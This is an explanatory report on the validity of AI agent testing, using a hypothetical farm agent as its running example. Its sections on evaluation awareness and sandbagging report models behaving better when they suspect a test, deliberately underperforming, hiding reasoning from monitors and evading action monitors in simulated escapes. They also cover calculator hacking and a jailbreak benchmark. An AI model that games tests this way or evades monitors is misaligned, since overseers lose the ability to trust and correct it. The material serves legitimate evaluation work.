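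These scores come from asking a model directly whether it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) objects to this whole approach because a model that answers correctly when asked may never have considered the question during the task. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, provided the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

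Williams and colleagues compared tests with real traffic at OpenAI. They also built a "simulated deployment", in which a model continues users' real conversations with an earlier model. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 classified each record as a test or real use, and a monitor looked for reasoning about how the developers check the model.

| Origin of the record | Classified as a test | Contains reasoning about the checking |
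|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for gaming the grader | 100% | 76% |
| Public programming test | 100% | 29% |
| Private programming test | 99.5% | 17% |
| Mathematics competition | 99.9% | 1.5% |

Most of the clues were crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The false alarms in real use came mostly from people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork. If an engineer writes 300 e-mails in the same tidy style, each with exactly one difficulty, the farm's agent can probably recognise them as tests.

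### Whether recognition changes behaviour

An agent's ability to recognise tests distorts the results only if it behaves differently when it suspects one. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 99% of test runs and 5% of real ones, and breaks a rule in 2% of the runs it believes are real but never when it suspects a test. It then breaks the rule in 0.02% of test runs and 1.9% of real ones. It has a 94% chance of completing 300 test runs without a violation, and the usual calculation would then put its failure rate below 1%, although the true rate in use is almost twice that.

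It is less clear whether real models behave like this. peralice placed models in a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, and sometimes told them in an added line that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without that line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

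In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI studied how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling the agents that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

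The two findings may be compatible, because the line peralice added also named the purpose of the test, and the models were different. If Hsu and Arnesen are right, the agent's guess about what the tester wants matters more than whether it suspects a test. The farm's agent might ignore a warning in the robot's log because it thinks the test measures persistence, although it would stop and ask on a working farm. An engineer therefore cannot simply mark down every good result, since some agents may be safer in use than in the test.

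Other evidence is just as mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model's behaviour changes little when it states that it is in a test. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who treat recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it as separate abilities. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend.

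Developers have begun to publish figures on how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reviewed records of its behavioural audits using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. In 43% of the records, awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. The objection is fair, because readers cannot correct a safety result without knowing the direction and size of the error. One outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

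A facility can measure part of the effect by running each scenario twice, once as written and once without the obvious clues that it is a test, and reporting the difference in failures. A small difference suggests only that those clues had little effect, since the agent may have noticed others. Li and colleagues also want evaluators to publish a score for how recognisable each test is, which would take little effort and help a buyer decide how much weight to give the rest of the report.

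### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberately underperforming on a test. A model might do this to avoid restrictions or further training that could follow a high score. Sandbagging can make a dangerous model look safe, as a weak test can.

An evaluator may notice signs that a model is performing below its ability, such as failing easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same kind, or making errors too consistent for guesswork. Strong elicitation can also reveal hidden ability. If a model is poor at hacking but becomes good at it after a few hours of extra training on correct answers, it probably had most of the skill already. If its performance doesn't change, that is weaker evidence that it lacks the skill, because the training may not have worked.

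Sandbagging also makes measurements of evaluation awareness less reliable. A model that can tell tests from real use could hide this ability by classifying test records as real use. Its AUROC would then fall towards 0.5, the score expected of a model that cannot tell them apart.

### How far visible reasoning can be trusted

Many models work through a problem in writing before they act. Evaluators read this text, called a chain of thought, to find out why an agent did something and whether it suspected a test. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that this and other foundations of oversight could weaken. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which reports the institute's measurements since then, finds that many of the properties that let people catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had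 expected.

In AISI's tests, recent models solved harder problems than their predecessors without writing down any steps. They were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), though this was hard to sustain over very long texts. In simulated escapes from a closed computer environment, recent models more often evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful. It tested models under explicit instructions and has no figures on how often they hide reasoning in ordinary use.

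The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links models' ability to reason silently to better basic training and some changes in model design. It links their control over their written reasoning to later training stages. Developers want most of these improvements for other reasons.

For a test engineer, visible reasoning is therefore useful mainly when it reveals a problem. If the farm agent reasons that the neighbour's message looks like a test, the engineer should discard that run or report it separately. The engineer learns little from the absence of such a thought. In the table above, for example, the detector identified almost every record of the mathematics competition as a test, but the model's reasoning mentioned the checking in only 1.5% of them.

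### Forecasting real use and checking the forecast

The most direct way to find out whether a test predicts behaviour is to write down a forecast, put the product into use and compare the two. Williams and colleagues did this with their simulated deployment for four releases of GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations. They cut off each old conversation after a user message and had the new model write only the next answer. The same grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these answers and, after the release, in real traffic. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the forecasts before looking at the real figures.

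When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 92% of comparable cases, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. On average, though, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same as with the previous model, because many rates barely changed. It was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories that did change noticeably.

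The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers when the real figure was 35.2. A buyer who needs a guarantee cannot accept an error by a factor of 21. Encouragingly, Williams and colleagues found that the largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real technical environments, and less from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

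Agents make such a copy harder to build, because each tool call depends on the state of files and outside services. For programming work, the researchers used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge model asked to pick the real run from each pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original run, a matching copy of the files, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean that the judge could not tell the difference.

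Outside evaluators can rarely use this method on a developer's own data because, as OpenAI acknowledges, real conversations are private. Older public conversations are still informative, although the average error with them was a factor of 2.4 instead of 1.75. A testing facility may find the method easier to use for a single customer. The farm has its own mailbox, schedule and order history, and can let the facility replay last year's messages to the new agent if data protection law allows it. The facility can then return after three months and count how many of its forecasts were right. If it did this for every customer, it would gradually learn how far to trust its own tests.

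### Whether a real field hides the test

Realistic physical sites could give the European facilities an advantage, because a model that recognises tests by their tidy format should detect fewer signs of a test there. In a real field, mud gets on the camera, the radio link drops out and unexpected weeds appear, and such details are hard to invent.

But the model receives only text, camera images and readings from the robot, and any of these can reveal that it is being tested. For example, a map might be labelled "trial plot 3", a mailbox might contain no messages older than last Monday, or a supplier might always confirm within a second. An agent that saw the ROSE Challenge's coloured discs through the robot's camera could easily suspect a trial. Using a real field also doesn't make the agent's correspondence more realistic.

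The experiments above support the case only indirectly, because they took place in software. They show that real data make a test harder to recognise. A facility could test fairly cheaply whether real ground does so as well. It would have the same agent direct the same robot for 100 sessions at the test site and 100 on working farms, remove the place names from the logs, and ask several models to sort the logs by type of site. With that many sessions, an AUROC near 0.5 would have a margin of error of about 0.08 either way. The facility should also compare how often the agent broke a rule at each type of site, because the agent's behaviour is what matters to the farmer.

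If tests on working farms turned out to be much harder for the agent to recognise, the facility could move some of its work there, especially the unannounced messages. The test of whether the blades stop for a person would have to stay at the facility and use a dummy, because nobody should send an unsuspecting person into the robot's path. For that test, the engineer can at least make sure that nothing in the agent's schedule, maps or mail marks the day as unusual.

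## Keeping a result valid when the agent changes

A test report describes the agent as it was when it was tested. Suppose the facility finishes in March and reports that the farm's agent makes a mistake in 1% of its e-mails. In May, the underlying model's developer replaces it with a newer version. The farmer still sees the same name on the screen, but nobody has tested the agent with the new model.

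A weeding robot changes mainly when its maker changes it, but many people can change the farm's agent, including some who don't know about the test.

| What changes | Example | Who knows | Does the old result hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer switches to a newer version | The developer, and the agent's provider if somebody tells it | Only for limits that other software enforces |
| Scaffold | A new rule for when to ask the farmer | The provider | Not for tasks that the rule affects |
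| Tools | A supplier redesigns its order page | The supplier | Not for ordering, but still for weeding |
| Memory | A note that one neighbour "never minds" the robot | Often nobody | Only if the test included similar notes |
| Instructions | The farmer asks for shorter replies | The farmer | Not for correspondence |
| Users | A new employee words requests differently | The farm | Yes, if the test covered such wording |
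| Other agents | A supplier lets its own agent answer e-mail | The supplier | Doubtful for anything the two agents arrange |

The report should therefore identify exactly what the engineer tested. For a bank's agent, Hsu and colleagues list at least the model and its version, the scaffold and its settings, the tools, the access rights, the operating environment, the person accountable, and when all this was in force. An agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same agent with access to live accounts.

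News of a change may not reach the people who need it. Article 53 of the AI Act, which appears with this year's amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires developers of general-purpose models to keep their documentation up to date for companies that build on them. It sets no period of notice before a change, so the agent's provider should agree one by contract or pay for access to a fixed version. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the Act is largely silent on how companies should tell one another about modifications. (CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.)

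CERRE also gives an example of a test result that becomes invalid even though the tested product has not changed. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of an operation and another to raise the alarm if the patient gets worse afterwards. The second system uses the first one's risk score to set its alarm threshold. When the first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, the scores improve, but they now differ from those the alarm system was tested with, so the alarm system may perform worse.

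### When a change requires a new assessment

The AI Act calls some changes substantial modifications. Under point 23 of the European Commission's edition of *Article 3*, a change is a substantial modification if it meets all of these conditions:

- It happens after the system is on the market or in service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or it alters the intended purpose that the provider had assessed.

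After a substantial modification, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer keeps using it. A change that the provider planned and assessed in advance is not substantial, however large it is. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment.

The European Commission's edition of *Recital 128* seems to set a lower threshold for a new assessment than the binding article, which requires that a change actually affect compliance. The recital calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A provider that switches to a new model can hardly know whether the change affects compliance without testing, so it has to repeat some tests before it can decide whether the law requires a new assessment.

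The concept comes from older product law. The Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding handbook on that law, treats updated software as a new product if three conditions hold together:

1. The update changes the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the risk has increased.
3. Somebody makes the updated product available or, where the relevant law covers this, puts it into service.

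Suppose a new model halves the number of mistakes in the agent's e-mails and creates no new hazard. The update does not meet the second condition for a substantial modification, so it is maintenance. The AI Act's definition does not mention hazards or increased risk, so it is less clear whether an improvement can "affect" compliance under the Act. Even after a substantial modification, the Blue Guide does not require anyone to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

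For many ordinary updates, it is unclear whether they count as substantial modifications. CERRE describes a shop that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants. The shop might retrain the system on the past year's applications or lower the score needed for the shortlist, or the vendor might replace the underlying model. Any of these changes could affect who gets an interview. CERRE wants the Commission to publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, and the Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

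If the farm's agent only weeds, places orders and answers routine mail, and is not a safety component, it never had a conformity assessment under the AI Act. There is therefore no assessed baseline against which to judge whether a change is substantial. The facility, the provider and the farm have to decide among themselves whether the facility's report still holds, and the report should state which changes end its validity.

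### Adaptation, learning and drift

An agent can also change without an update. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which this happens.

**Anticipated adaptation** is behaviour that is part of the agent's design, such as choosing among documented tools, looking up documents or using what it has read earlier in a conversation. It is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it and assessed its risks.

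**Continued learning** changes the model itself, for example when the provider keeps training it on the farm's mail. Such a change may be a substantial modification unless the first assessment covered it.

**Behavioural drift** is harder to classify. Over several months, the agent might store a dozen notes about neighbours who did not object to the robot, and then start it near their land without waiting for an answer. No one has changed a setting, and the modification has no clear date. The Blue Guide's test, however, assumes a distinct event such as a software update, and Nannini and colleagues consider this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current rules. They also doubt that a product has been made "available" again when the same installation merely behaves differently. The AI Act resolves that doubt for high-risk systems, since Article 43(4) applies even if the current customer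 keeps the system, but the lack of a distinct, datable event remains a problem.

They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A provider that cannot detect when its agent leaves the assessed range of behaviour cannot show that human oversight, accuracy and monitoring still work as the law requires.

The conclusion covers only agents whose drift is untraceable. The paper, published in April 2026, described the requirements as already binding, but the European Union has since postponed the high-risk duties, so the conclusion is now less urgent.

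The argument depends most on the claim by Nannini and colleagues that a provider cannot tell drift from ordinary variation unless it can replay the agent's tools, memory and rules. For common failures, sampling is enough to detect drift, without replay or knowledge of the cause. Suppose the agent normally makes a mistake in 1% of its replies, and a farm employee reads 50 randomly chosen replies a week, or 300 in six weeks. The farm calls the provider if seven or more of the 300 contain a mistake. It would make that call about 3% of the time if the agent were still at 1%, and about 80% of the time if the agent had drifted to 3%.

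Sampling is slow, though. In those six weeks, an agent that writes 40 messages a working day would send about 36 faulty ones instead of 12. Sampling is also nearly useless for rare failures. To detect a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 just as reliably, the employee would have to read 30,000 messages, almost three years of the farm's mail. If the rare failure is an e-mail that sends a contractor into the robot's path, the provider needs a limit in the software rather than sampling.

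A provider can also remove most causes of drift by fixing the model version, locking the list of tools and clearing the memory after each task, although the farmer would then have to mention the beehives every time. Alternatively, it could declare the memory in advance. Article 43(4) exempts predetermined changes in systems that "continue to learn", and Recital 128 describes learning as automatically adapting how functions are carried out. A memory that changes the agent's habits arguably fits that description. The provider would still have to set limits to the changes and show that the agent stays within them.

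The conclusion is therefore convincing for a high-risk agent that has unrestricted memory, acquires new tools by itself and works without regular checks, but it does not rule out high-risk agents in general. Nannini and colleagues are right that the methods are immature, and they report that no one has published validated tools for assessing drift in groups of interacting agents.

### Snapshots, thresholds and change plans

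Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versioned snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules at fixed intervals. For the farm, the provider could save one every night and before every update, along with the exact model version and the instructions. If the agent promises a neighbour something odd on Thursday, an engineer can load Wednesday's snapshot, send the same message 20 times and see how often the agent repeats the promise. Removing the newest notes and trying again would show whether they were the cause.

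Snapshots have two weaknesses. The provider usually rents the model, so it cannot replay a snapshot once the developer withdraws that version, and it should keep the agent's answers as well as its settings. The agent's memory also contains personal data, which people may ask the farm to erase. Nannini and colleagues argue that data protection and conformity both call for a bounded, auditable and erasable memory. That is true of the live memory, but archived copies make erasure harder, so the provider needs a short retention period and a way to delete one person's data from every copy.

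A regression set is a fixed collection of scenarios that the engineer runs again after each change to the agent. If the scenarios change too, a difference in the score may come from them rather than from the agent. As with other test data, the facility should keep the set private and run a fresh group of scenarios alongside it each time.

The engineer should compare every new version with the one that the facility originally assessed. Suppose five successive updates each raise the failure rate by 0.4 percentage points, taking it from 1% to 3%. Detecting just the first increase would take about 9,200 runs of each version, so comparing each version with the previous one would probably miss every increase. CERRE suggests a similar legal safeguard, a periodic check on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, but warns that it would add to companies' work.

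A drift threshold is a result, such as the seven mistakes in 300 replies, that triggers a fixed response. The response should begin with an investigation, because the agent may still be good. If the farm repeats that check every six weeks, it has about a one in four chance of at least one false alarm a year. One severe violation, however, should be enough to stop the agent at once.

Change plans set out in advance which updates a provider may make. In the United States, a December 2022 law allows the Food and Drug Administration to approve such a plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, explains how it will test each one and assesses their risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new application. The European Commission proposed similar plans for medical devices in December 2025. EU guidance already includes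 a flowchart and examples to help device makers tell significant software changes from minor ones.

The plan for the farm's agent might let the provider install a newer model from the same developer if the permissions stay the same, every script for the spending cap passes, failures on the regression set do not rise significantly, and the old version remains available for a month. A plan that allowed "any better model" would make the first assessment nearly worthless, because the assessor can approve in advance the test a future model must take, but not its result.

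A plan also needs an end date. Under Article 44, a notified body's certificate can last up to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the listed sensitive uses. If the developer replaced its model every two months, the agent could go through 24 models in four years. Hsu and colleagues set their reliability claims to expire on a fixed date or after a material change, whichever comes first. They sort changes into those that void the claim, those that require some new tests and those that don't affect it.

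### Monitoring after sale

Providers of high-risk systems must also collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. The European Commission's edition of *Article 72* requires a monitoring plan and, where relevant, an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems. This analysis could reveal the problem with the hospital's alarm thresholds, provided the two vendors exchange data. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan.

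The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It would cover a robot that injures a walker, but not one that stops just short of hitting one. An engineer would want to know about both, so the farm's contract with the provider should require reports of near misses and wrong orders, with the snapshot from that day, whether or not the agent is high-risk.

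### A new model for the farm's agent

Suppose the provider replaces only the model in May. The engineer does not have to repeat everything. (The times are rough estimates for this invented case.)

| Test | What the engineer does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's stopping time and response to faults | Skips it, because the model plays no part | None |
| Spending cap, address list and map limits | Runs the scripts again to check the connections | An hour |
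| Attack on the payment program | Repeats it if the new model is better at hacking | Several days |
| Program that judges the subject of e-mails | Repeats the test if this program uses the new model | Half a day |
| Orders and correspondence | Compares the old and new versions | One to two days |
| Weeding | Compares the two versions' plans, then tries unfamiliar ones in the field | Several days |

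The comparison of orders and correspondence has to be large enough to detect a rise in failures that would matter to the farm. A rise from 1% to 3% means six faulty messages a week instead of two. The number of runs needed for each version is

n = (z₁₋α √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₁₋β √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old failure rate, p₂ is the higher rate that the engineer wants to detect, and p̄ is their average. α is the risk of raising a false alarm, and β is the risk of missing a real rise. With α at 5% and β at 20%, the z values are 1.645 and 0.842:

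n = (1.645 × 0.1980 + 0.842 × 0.1975)² ÷ 0.02² ≈ 605

The engineer therefore needs about 605 independent runs of each version, or 1,210 in total. For only a 10% risk of missing the rise, the engineer needs about 840 runs of each version.

Giving both versions the same scenarios can reduce the number of scenarios needed. If the new version fails wherever the old one failed, and in another 2% of scenarios, about 340 scenarios are enough. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, using the same scenarios makes almost no difference to the number needed. About 300 runs of the new version alone are also enough if earlier tests have established the old version's 1% failure rate very precisely, but three failures in 300 earlier runs do not establish it that precisely.

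This takes little time on a computer. If a conversation takes ten minutes and the facility runs 50 at a time, 1,210 runs take about four hours. Checking the scores takes a person another seven hours, if they read the 24 or so failures and a tenth of the passes at three minutes each. The provider could also have the new version draft replies to real mail for three weeks while the old version still writes the replies that are sent. That would yield about 600 realistic comparisons, but it would not show how people would have reacted to the new replies.

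The same comparison in the field would take about 400 hours at 20 minutes a run, or two-thirds of the robot's working season. The developer might release another model before the comparison ended. The engineer should instead give both versions last year's maps, weather and messages, and compare the plans they make. If the new version chooses the same fields, times and routes, the blades will do the same work as before. Only new kinds of plan, such as weeding at dusk, need field runs.

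### How often developers test frontier models

Frontier evaluators mostly time their assessments to model releases, as METR did when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. Article 55 of the AI Act sets no interval for the evaluations it requires. The Code of Practice asks signatories to update their report to the AI Office at least every six months for their most capable models, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed or a more capable one will follow within a month. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 called for a new full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation.

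Leading developers can release new models at shorter intervals than these. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, followed its predecessor after about two months. A release is a convenient time to test because evaluators have a fixed model to examine, but the farm's scaffold, tools and memory keep changing between releases, and the developer does not see those changes.

A capability result can also become outdated while the model stays the same, for example when somebody builds a better scaffold. The facility should therefore check both the model version and the date of the developer's hacking evaluation before deciding how thoroughly to attack the farm's payment program.

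## Who can run which tests, and with what access

The facility that tests the farm's agent needs to know how good the underlying model is at hacking, but it can't easily measure that itself. A full evaluation takes specialists and often a version of the model that ordinary customers can't access. Organisations that have both usually lack a field, a weeding robot and staff who can judge a seed order, so several bodies have to share the work.

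| Body | Mandate | Skills | Access to the model | Independence and money | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector testing facility | Help providers test products before sale | Field sites, sector experts, measurement | Whatever the client supplies | Client helps choose the tests; public subsidy and fees | Test report |
| Notified body | Third-party conformity assessment, where the law requires it | Product law, audits, technical files | Documents and data; the trained model as a last resort | Independent by law, but the provider pays | Certificate or refusal |
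| Regulatory sandbox | Supervised development and testing before sale | Law, with technical experts if needed | Whatever the provider agrees to | Public authority; free core services for small firms | Exit report |
| EU AI Office and contractors | Enforce the rules for general-purpose models and some systems | Frontier risks, partly through contractors | Can demand it | Public authority; mainly EU budget | Orders and fines |
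| Article 84 structure | Test and advise for authorities | Not yet settled | Through the authority | Works for authorities, not providers | Test result or advice |
| National AI security institute | Research and advice to government | Frontier evaluation | Mostly by agreement with developers | Public money | Findings without legal force |
| Private evaluator | Set by contract or its own mission | Varies widely | By agreement | Clients or donors | Report or opinion |
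| Developer or provider | Responsible for its own product | Knows the product best | Complete for its own model, limited for a rented one | Not independent | Release decision; declaration of conformity |

Only the provider or a notified body can conclude that a system conforms to the law, and only authorities can order it off the market. Everyone else who tests a system produces evidence. Public funding does not guarantee a tester's independence. For example, a national institute may depend on developers for early access to their next model, and a very critical report could make that access harder to get.

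### Notified bodies

In early 2026, no organisation held a designation under the AI Act. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects designation procedures to start only after further EU and national rules are in place, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and assess the first devices before the duties apply in August 2028. Team-NB expects bottlenecks, partly because assessments take more work without harmonised standards. Its members have an interest in a later deadline, but the timetable is tight regardless. The transitional rule for existing medical device bodies eases the pressure somewhat.

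A body is designated to assess only certain types of system. The European Union uses one set of codes for the product or biometric use and another for the technology, and a body needs the right combination to assess a given system. The code that mentions agents covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes". But systems based on general-purpose models have their own code, so on a literal reading most of today's agents fall under that code and few fall under the one that mentions agents.

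No combination of codes fits the farm's agent. The list has no code for office software, and it no longer includes machinery because the European Union moved machines to a different part of the Act. A notified body for machinery could therefore assess an agent that acts as a robot's safety component even if no authority has checked the body's competence against these codes.

Notified bodies have more access than testing facilities. Annex VII of the AI Act gives them access to the relevant training and test data and lets them run their own tests if the provider's tests are not good enough. If all other reasonable means fail, they can also ask for the trained model, including its parameters. These powers apply to biometric systems and to AI in products such as medical devices. But a provider that rents its model cannot hand over parameters it has never had, so it needs a contract that obliges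 the model's developer to cooperate.

### The AI Office and Article 84

The European Commission's AI Office can require access to a general-purpose model, whereas most evaluators have to ask for it. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the office evaluate a model if documents do not show whether the provider complies, or if the office needs to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

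In July 2026 the European Union gave the AI Office similar powers over some AI systems. It can order access and explanations, inspect premises and appoint outside experts. These powers cover systems provided by the developer of the underlying model or by a company in the same group, and systems that form part of very large online platforms. If the model's developer sells the farm's agent itself, the AI Office supervises both the model and the agent. If an independent company builds the agent on a rented model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the agent. National authorities still supervise systems related to regulated products, so an agent sold as part of the robot would probably not come under the AI Office.

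The AI Office is also responsible for third-party conformity assessments of the high-risk systems it supervises. Notified bodies carry out these assessments on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays them. The assessments will mainly cover biometric systems, because regulated products are mostly outside the AI Office's remit.

For technical help, the AI Office turns to contractors. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission opened a tender worth 9 million euros in May 2025. It has six lots. Under the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, five lots deal with specific risks:

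- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- hacking
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- wider effects on society

For each of these lots, contractors are to hold workshops that produce risk scenarios and thresholds, and to develop new evaluation tools. The European Commission says the remaining lot concerns the safety and security of agents. The lots average 1.5 million euros each, a small fraction of one testing facility's budget.

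The tools from the five risk lots will be private to the Commission. That protects them from contamination, but it also prevents testing facilities from using them and outsiders from checking them. The Commission could still share a method or a few retired test tasks with the facilities without revealing its current tests.

The testing support structures of Article 84 would also work for authorities. The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 84 Union AI Testing Support Structures* gives their purpose as supporting enforcement and strengthening the member states' capacities. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance sets their tasks, which include testing products at an authority's request and developing new methods of analysis. The European Commission's edition of the article also lists the task of giving independent advice to the Commission, the authorities and the board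 of national representatives.

The Commission "shall designate" at least one such structure but does not appear to have done so yet. A laboratory from one of the four sector facilities might be a candidate for physical products. It would then have to keep its work for inspectors separate from its work for manufacturers, because it might have to test a robot it had earlier helped to improve.

### Regulatory sandboxes

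Every member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the AI Act originally required. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto et al., 2025) divides the process into 29 activities, from advice before the application to monitoring after the exit. It distinguishes a core sandbox, where an authority gives legal guidance, from an extended one that adds technical tests. An authority can run the core sandbox alone but needs technical experts, such as research centres, private firms or notified bodies, for the extended one. A sector testing facility could supply a realistic site for these tests.

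Neither the authority nor the experts certify the product. The company receives an exit report it can later use as supporting evidence in an audit, and it remains liable for any damage during the tests. A notified body that advised the company could face a conflict of interest if the company later applied to it for a certificate. The AI Act's conditions for notified bodies, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 126*, include being independent and having no conflicts of interest.

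The farm's robot may have to wait to enter a sandbox. For high-risk AI in machinery, the European Union applies the sandbox rules only once machinery law contains matching AI requirements, which must apply by August 2028. Until then, member states may allow tests of such AI in real conditions under a separate framework. They must first notify the Commission of the framework, and the provider must agree a test plan with the authority. If the agent only plans routes and has no safety function, it could enter an ordinary sandbox without the robot's safety system.

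The AI Office may open its own sandbox for the systems it supervises. Small companies get priority, but few of them develop both a general-purpose model and the system built on it.

### The Luxembourg pilot

*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani et al., 2026) describes open-source software for the technical part of a sandbox and reports a first trial. Most of the team work at the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST). The team derived 11 requirements from the AI Act, talks with authorities and European projects, and their own experience as testers.

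| Requirement | What the software should do | Use in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Customisation | Fit tests and measures to each product | Not exercised |
| External tests | Combine tools from different makers | Partly exercised |
| Dashboards | Show each role the results it needs | Partly exercised |
| Open-source core | Let authorities and outsiders inspect the code | Not exercised |
| Plug-ins | Let others add tests without changing the core | Not exercised |
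| Portability | Run inside the provider's own systems | Not exercised |
| Access control | Separate what provider, authority and tester may see | Not exercised |
| Reports | Produce reports for different readers from the same evidence | Partly exercised |
| Audit trail | Reveal any later change to a result | Not exercised; the pilot generated no logs |
| Shared data model | Store all results in one format | Exercised |
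| Cybersecurity | Protect the system under test and the evidence | Depends largely on the host |

EUSAIR, an EU-funded project that coordinates sandbox pilots, ran the trial and took the place of the authority. The product, made by an Italian startup, was a chatbot that helps companies write data protection impact assessments in English, French and Italian. LIST supplied the technical tester, EUSAIR supplied the legal experts, and the startup supplied a product manager and a developer.

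The tester ran two tests. StrongReject, a public benchmark, measures how well a model resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards. The other test, written for the pilot, compared how well different models completed the assessments in different languages. A substantial share of the attacks succeeded in the first StrongReject run. The startup then added safeguards, and the chatbot did better in the next run. EUSAIR attached the software's report to its exit report.

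The startup fixed a real weakness before selling the product, which is what a sandbox is for. But Buscemi and colleagues give no success rates, so readers cannot judge how much the product improved. The second run reused the benchmark that had guided the repair, and new attacks would have been a better check. Since no national authority took part, the pilot could not show whether one would rely on such a report.

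The pilot also did not test the whole software. The tester ran both tests outside it and imported the results. The pilot did not use the component that runs tests or the one that profiles the product with a language model. Buscemi and colleagues claim only that the parts for combining and reporting results are feasible, and the evidence supports this.

For the farm's agent, the report may be most useful for showing what nobody tested. The tester normally chooses the tests together with the provider, who has a motive to leave out tests its system might do badly on. The authority can prescribe a minimum set, and the software lists the chosen tests in the report, so a reader can see that a report on the agent covers weeding but not hidden instructions in e-mails. The software has 10 tests so far, including some for agents, but the chatbot in the pilot did only one job and did not control a robot.

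Even with a common format, people still have to interpret the results. In the pilot, technical, legal and subject experts interpreted the same results differently. The software could store a robot's stopping distance beside the agent's error rate in e-mails, but somebody would still have to decide what they mean together.

### Programmes in the United States and the United Kingdom

In August 2026 the White House finished a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that an executive order of 2 June set the deadline, and that the tests are meant to take place before a model's wide release. Rogue agents had broken into real companies only weeks before the framework was finished, which gave developers some reason to cooperate. But the tests are voluntary, so the government cannot use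 them to examine a model if its developer refuses.

New York State announced a testing centre in November. According to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), more than 80 scientists will stay at their own institutions, independently evaluate the most advanced models, and develop measurements and standards. Donors gave 30 million dollars, the state university system put in an initial 25 million for research, and the state is adding further support. The researchers can use Empire AI, a 500-million-dollar public-private computing programme. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that they will examine, among other things, whether people can manipulate the systems or use them to obtain dangerous results.

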